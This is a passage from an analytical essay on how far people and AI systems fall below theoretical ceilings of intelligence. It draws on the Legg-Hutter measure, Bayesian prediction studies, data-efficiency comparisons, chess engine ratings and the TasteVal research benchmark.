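One possible justification for Hutter's preferred scale is that averages on it are meaningful. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at the start, then acts either like an agent that scores 0.5 on the Legg-Hutter measure or like one that scores 0.9, depending on the result. Its expected reward is 0.7, halfway between them. On the 1/(1 − I) scale, the original two agents score 2 and 10, but the coin-tossing agent scores 3.3 instead of the halfway value, 6. In general, a rescaling preserves all such averages only if it changes nothing but the zero point and the size of the unit. This is a better argument for the scale than the one Hutter gives, at least for someone who cares about expected reward. It has less force for someone whose agent will enter a contest that it loses if it makes a single error.

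Another good reason to measure optimization power and message length on a logarithmic scale is that quantities on it add up. The chance of guessing the codes to two independent safes is the product of the chances of guessing each, but the bits add, so two 10-bit safes make a 20-bit problem. This doesn't show that an agent scoring 20 bits is twice as intelligent as one scoring 10.

A scale can also be useful by predicting something outside the test. The difference between two Elo ratings, for example, predicts the results of future games well. AI measures have a weaker record. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures from real work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal work is much messier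 than the benchmark tasks, so the two kinds of horizon may measure different things. Even so, the gap may be this large when people use a benchmark horizon to predict how much real research an AI can do.

If real work took AI a constant multiple longer to master than benchmark tasks, dividing every horizon by that multiple would correct the horizons, but it wouldn't establish whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that top the index. The index ranks models, but we can learn what score a job requires only by testing models on that job.

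## How far below each ceiling are people and current AI systems?

A ceiling just above human level would matter much more than one far out of reach. Researchers rarely know the best possible score, so most studies can't measure the distance to it and compare people with machines instead. This still gives a minimum distance for whoever is behind. If a person needs 20 questions to find the safe's code and a machine needs 12, the person is at least eight questions short of the best possible result, even if nobody knows that the minimum is ten. The comparison doesn't show how much further the machine could improve.

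### Chollet's ball and Yudkowsky's scale

In his post about conversion ratios, Chollet compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. Towell takes him to mean that human intelligence is already close to that point. Chollet says machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but that people can get most of these from external tools.

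Yudkowsky, by contrast, puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein on one long scale, with the last two almost touching because all human brains have nearly the same design. The scale continues far beyond Einstein, and a machine moving up it would soon pass through the whole human range. But a narrow human range would also fit Chollet's view, since people who are all close to a ceiling must be close to one another. We therefore can't infer from the narrow range how much room there is above it. Hutter doubts that people are near the top, but he has no measurement either.

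In support of Chollet, Towell notes that people scored about 85% on the original ARC puzzles, while AI systems scored much lower with far more data. AI has since caught up on tests of this kind. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, so typical successful players used at least about twice as many actions as necessary. Chollet could reply that Astra had vastly more experience before it saw the games, which would count against it under his formula.

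Towell's main objection is that a tool such as a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can still consider only about seven at once, and some patterns don't show up in any set of seven.

For example, suppose eight switches are each up or down at random, and a light is on when an odd number of them are up. Anyone who looks at only seven switches will find no connection with the light, because the eighth can always reverse the result. But someone who thinks of counting can check the switches one at a time and remember only whether the number up so far is odd or even, so a small working memory makes the rule hard to discover but not hard to use.

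Towell's real-world example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein's shape depends on many interactions at once, and people failed for decades to solve the problem, even with supercomputers. In principle, a person with enough paper could do AlphaFold's arithmetic by hand, but no one lives long enough to finish it. So the disagreement is partly about whether speed counts as intelligence.

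AlphaFold also learned from more than 100,000 known protein structures, so it is better evidence of skill than of efficient learning. Towell agrees with Chollet that people are close to the optimum in how little data they need to learn, but he argues that this is only one dimension of intelligence and that people are much further from the best possible result in others. Neither author measures the distance in any dimension.

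### How well do people use what they know?

In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006), Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum compared people's predictions with Bayes-optimal ones. They asked people to predict, for example, a film's total earnings from its takings so far, or a man's lifespan from his current age. They then calculated the optimal answers from real data on films and lifespans.

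The best way to predict depends on the subject. Most lifespans are fairly close to the average, so the best prediction for an 18-year-old is roughly the average lifespan, and the best prediction rises only slowly with age. Film takings vary enormously, so the best prediction is roughly a fixed multiple of what a film has earned so far. People's median answers followed the right pattern in both cases and were close to the optimum for most subjects tested. One exception was the reigns of the pharaohs, whose length people overestimated.

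A median can be accurate even when most individuals are not. If the best answer is 80 and five people say 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, the median is exactly right, but their average error is 12. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that the results could have come from people who each remembered only a few examples. In 2013, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected more broadly that researchers who find people to be optimal tend to report the tasks where people do well. Marcus and Davis pointed to similar tasks where people do badly.

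The study therefore measured the crowd's distance from a ceiling rather than any individual's. It also tested people on subjects they had been learning about all their lives, so we can't use its results to judge how efficiently they learned.

### Testing transformers against exact answers

We can calculate the best possible predictions for a small artificial world, but not for ordinary text. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small neural networks in several such worlds and compared the networks' uncertainty with that of an exact Bayesian calculation.

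In one test, a secret code paired each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters received some of the pairs and had to predict the output for a new input. After 12 pairs, eight equally likely outputs remained, so the correct uncertainty was exactly 3 bits. There were about 2.4 × 10^18 possible codes, far too many to memorise. On average, the transformer came within about 0.003 bits of the correct uncertainty.

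Two predictors can be equally uncertain and still favour different outputs, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full sets of probabilities, which were very close too. A network of similar size with no mechanism for relating different parts of the sequence was off by 1.85 bits.

In another world, a hidden process moves between five states and gives off a signal at each step, and the transformer must track which state is likely. Its average error was less than 0.0001 bits on sequences as long as those in its training. On sequences two and a half times as long, the error was nearly 400 times as large but still small, at about 0.03 bits.

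*Learning Source Structure* (2026) reports a similar result for a transformer with only two layers. In one test, the sequence so far contains no evidence about which of 64 symbols will come next, so the best prediction gives each symbol an equal chance. The transformer's loss was about 0.0004 bits above the minimum, compared with about 0.34 bits above it for a method based on counting the symbols that had already appeared.

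These are some of the few direct measurements of how far a machine is from a ceiling, and the distance is tiny. But the ceiling limits how well a trained network uses the data in front of it, not how efficiently it learned the skill. For the secret codes, training used 9.6 million puzzles (150,000 steps with 64 new puzzles each), while most people would understand the rule after a one-sentence explanation. The tests also used the same kind of puzzle as the training, so they don't show that a large language model is close to optimal on questions about the real world.

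### How much data do people and models need?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading AI models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as data:

| What we count | A person up to age 18 | A model trained on 50 trillion tokens | Who gets more |
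|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 200 million tokens | 50 trillion tokens | the model, by 250,000 times |
| All the senses, on Patel's estimate | tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | 50 trillion tokens | the model, by roughly 100 to 5,000 times |
| Signals from one eye to the brain | about 4 × 10^15 bits | about 2 × 10^14 bits | the person, by about 20 times |

The last row uses a 2006 estimate by Kristin Koch and colleagues that the human retina sends about 10 million bits a second, and it assumes that a token of text carries about four bits.

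Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, calls the raw sensory bitrate meaningless because so much of it is redundant. Someone looking at a computer screen for an hour receives a huge number of bits but sees much the same thing throughout. Patel adds that people born blind or deaf are generally as intelligent as anyone else. Deaf people who rely on reading and sign language may take in far fewer than 200 million words. The last row therefore probably overstates how much data people learn from, perhaps by a great deal.

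Another explanation is that evolution did much of the learning before birth. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store anything like a trained model's parameters, which take up terabytes. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but it has about 3 billion letters with four possible values each, so it holds less than 1 gigabyte. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and goals for the learning process. But even a short prior can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, knowing that a mint's coins are all nearly fair saves dozens of tosses.

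A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much people's expectations help them. People finished a simple video game in under two minutes when it had recognisable ladders, keys and monsters. When the researchers disguised these and other visual cues, people took more than 20 minutes. The experiment doesn't show which of those expectations come from evolution and which from childhood.

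The same problem affects a popular comparison between teenage drivers and self-driving cars. Patel says a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Knoche objects that driving lessons only fine-tune someone who has already had nearly two decades of general training. Patel allows for this by counting the teenager's first 16 years as training data, and still finds that self-driving cars have needed at least 1,000 times as much data.

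His best argument concerns learning after general training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, and a model may attempt each practice problem hundreds or thousands of times. But Gwern points to evidence that neural networks often learn about as efficiently as people or animals in like-for-like tests. These tests include giving language models a grammar book for a language they didn't know and comparing networks with newborn chicks raised in virtual reality.

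Both could be right, because they partly describe different kinds of learning. A model can pick up a new notation from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Training changes the parameters permanently and requires a lot of data.

Size might also explain some of the gap. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts the largest models at about 5 trillion parameters. Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, but he calculates that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less. His figure follows from the scaling law for language models:

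1. The part of the loss that comes from limited size is $A/N^{\alpha}$, and the part from limited data is $B/D^{\beta}$. For a given amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, the lowest total loss occurs when $\alpha$ times the first part equals $\beta$ times the second.
2. DeepMind's Chinchilla study estimated $\alpha$ at 0.34 and $\beta$ at 0.28. The first part is then about 0.82 times the second.
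3. An infinitely large model has no loss from limited size. The loss from limited data can therefore rise to 1.82 times its previous value without raising the total.
4. To get there, we can divide the data by $1.82^{1/0.28}$, which is about 8.5.

The calculation assumes the most economical balance between model size and data. Developers often train smaller models on more data than this, because small models are cheaper to run. If the loss from limited size were three times the loss from limited data, an infinitely large model would need about 140 times less data to reach the same loss. That would explain much of a 1,000-fold gap but still leave most of a 250,000-fold one.

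This dispute is only about the distance between people and machines. If people learn from less data because their brains process it better, models must be using far more than the minimum. But if people start with better priors, people and models have different minimums, and comparing how much data each uses doesn't show how close either is to its minimum. Nobody has separated the two explanations well enough to say how far people are from the ceiling implied by Chollet's definition.

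### Guessing the next word

One reader of Patel's essay objects that prediction loss is an unfair way to compare learning efficiency, because people would do much worse on it than language models.

Experiments support the reader's claim about people. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues showed people the beginning of a web text and asked them to guess the next token. People were right about 29% of the time, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right about 49% on the same data. In a second experiment, people judged how likely one token was compared with another, and they did worse than even quite small models.

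The participants had little practice, and guessing pieces of words is an unusual task for people. More practice might narrow the gap, but models have improved a lot since GPT-3.

This also changes the data comparison. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on about 40 gigabytes of text, or roughly 10 billion tokens. Gwern writes that even this model seems to predict text better than people. If so, a model can match people at this task with at most about 50 times as much language as a person gets by adulthood, rather than 250,000 times as much.

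But GPT-2 was far less capable than a person at almost everything else. Gwern suggests that people may be better at predicting the words that matter most, which an average over all words would hide.

Nobody knows the minimum number of bits per byte needed to encode English text, so these experiments measure the distance between people and machines. The extrapolated minimum is 0.593 bits per byte, though the true value could be lower. The best model in that study, at 0.638, would be about 8% above that. People are probably much further above the minimum, if Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per letter is roughly right.

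### How close are chess engines to perfect play?

Nobody can measure how far a person is from the top of the Legg-Hutter scale, because no program can compute AIXI's score. In chess, which is a single environment, at least the gap between people and machines is well known.

The highest human chess rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, which he reached in 2014. The best chess engines have ratings above 3,600 on the main computer lists. People and engines mostly play in separate pools, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. If they were, a 700-point lead would mean that the engine would score about 98% against Carlsen at his peak. The best human players are therefore at least several hundred points below the ceiling.

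Chess engines' distance from perfect play is known only for positions with few pieces. A game starts with 32 pieces. Researchers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer, including the kings, so anyone can check an engine's moves in those positions.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the best chess engines are close to perfect play. They draw nearly all their games against each other from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers now use unbalanced openings to get more decisive results. Most experts expect chess to be a draw with perfect play. If an engine drew 99 of 100 games against a perfect player and lost the other, the perfect player's rating would be only about 3.5 points higher.

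But draws between engines don't show that either could draw against a perfect player, because two engines with the same weakness might never exploit it in each other. New versions keep beating old ones from unbalanced openings, so the old versions were making mistakes in those positions.

### Choosing experiments

Performance in scientific research is harder to measure because there is no table of correct moves to check against. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well people and AI models do one part of research, choosing experiments and learning from the results.

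The test has eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The person or model being tested describes each experiment in words. The same separate AI agent then writes and runs the code for everyone, so good programmers have no advantage. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a total of 120 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, and at least two of them attempted each problem without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. They used the best human attempt on each problem as the baseline. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model took 20 to reach the same score, the model's multiplier is 2.

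Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This suggests that on problems like these, the best expert attempts used at least about twice as much computing as necessary, although the interval is wide enough that the gap could be much smaller. The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The pace of progress again depends on the scale used to measure it.

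The 2.3 measures the gap between people and machines, not the distance to the ceiling. There must be a ceiling, because even a researcher who guessed the right design immediately would have to run it once. If that run took two hours, the multiplier couldn't exceed 20. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems where the best achievable score is far above what experts reach, so models should also have plenty of room to improve.

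The experts were still better at some things. The strongest ones first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Neither the human submissions nor the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a structural component that was new to the research literature.

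The problems also came with a clear score to improve, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts, who had worked with the scores visible, would probably also have done worse without them.

In one part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn did estimate the distance to a ceiling. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each one and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt. A researcher who could predict every result would hardly need to run any experiments. But even the best possible predictor would make some errors, because the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time it is run. To estimate this minimum error, Jaffe and Sherburn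 ran 24 of the experiments nine times each.

They measured errors relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that the next score would equal the last one gave an error of 0.608. The estimated minimum was 0.211, and the best models were about halfway between the two. The true minimum is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out differences in how the coding agent might carry out the same instructions. If so, the models have covered more than half the distance. At the rate of improvement so far, future models would cover 90% of it by about October 2030.
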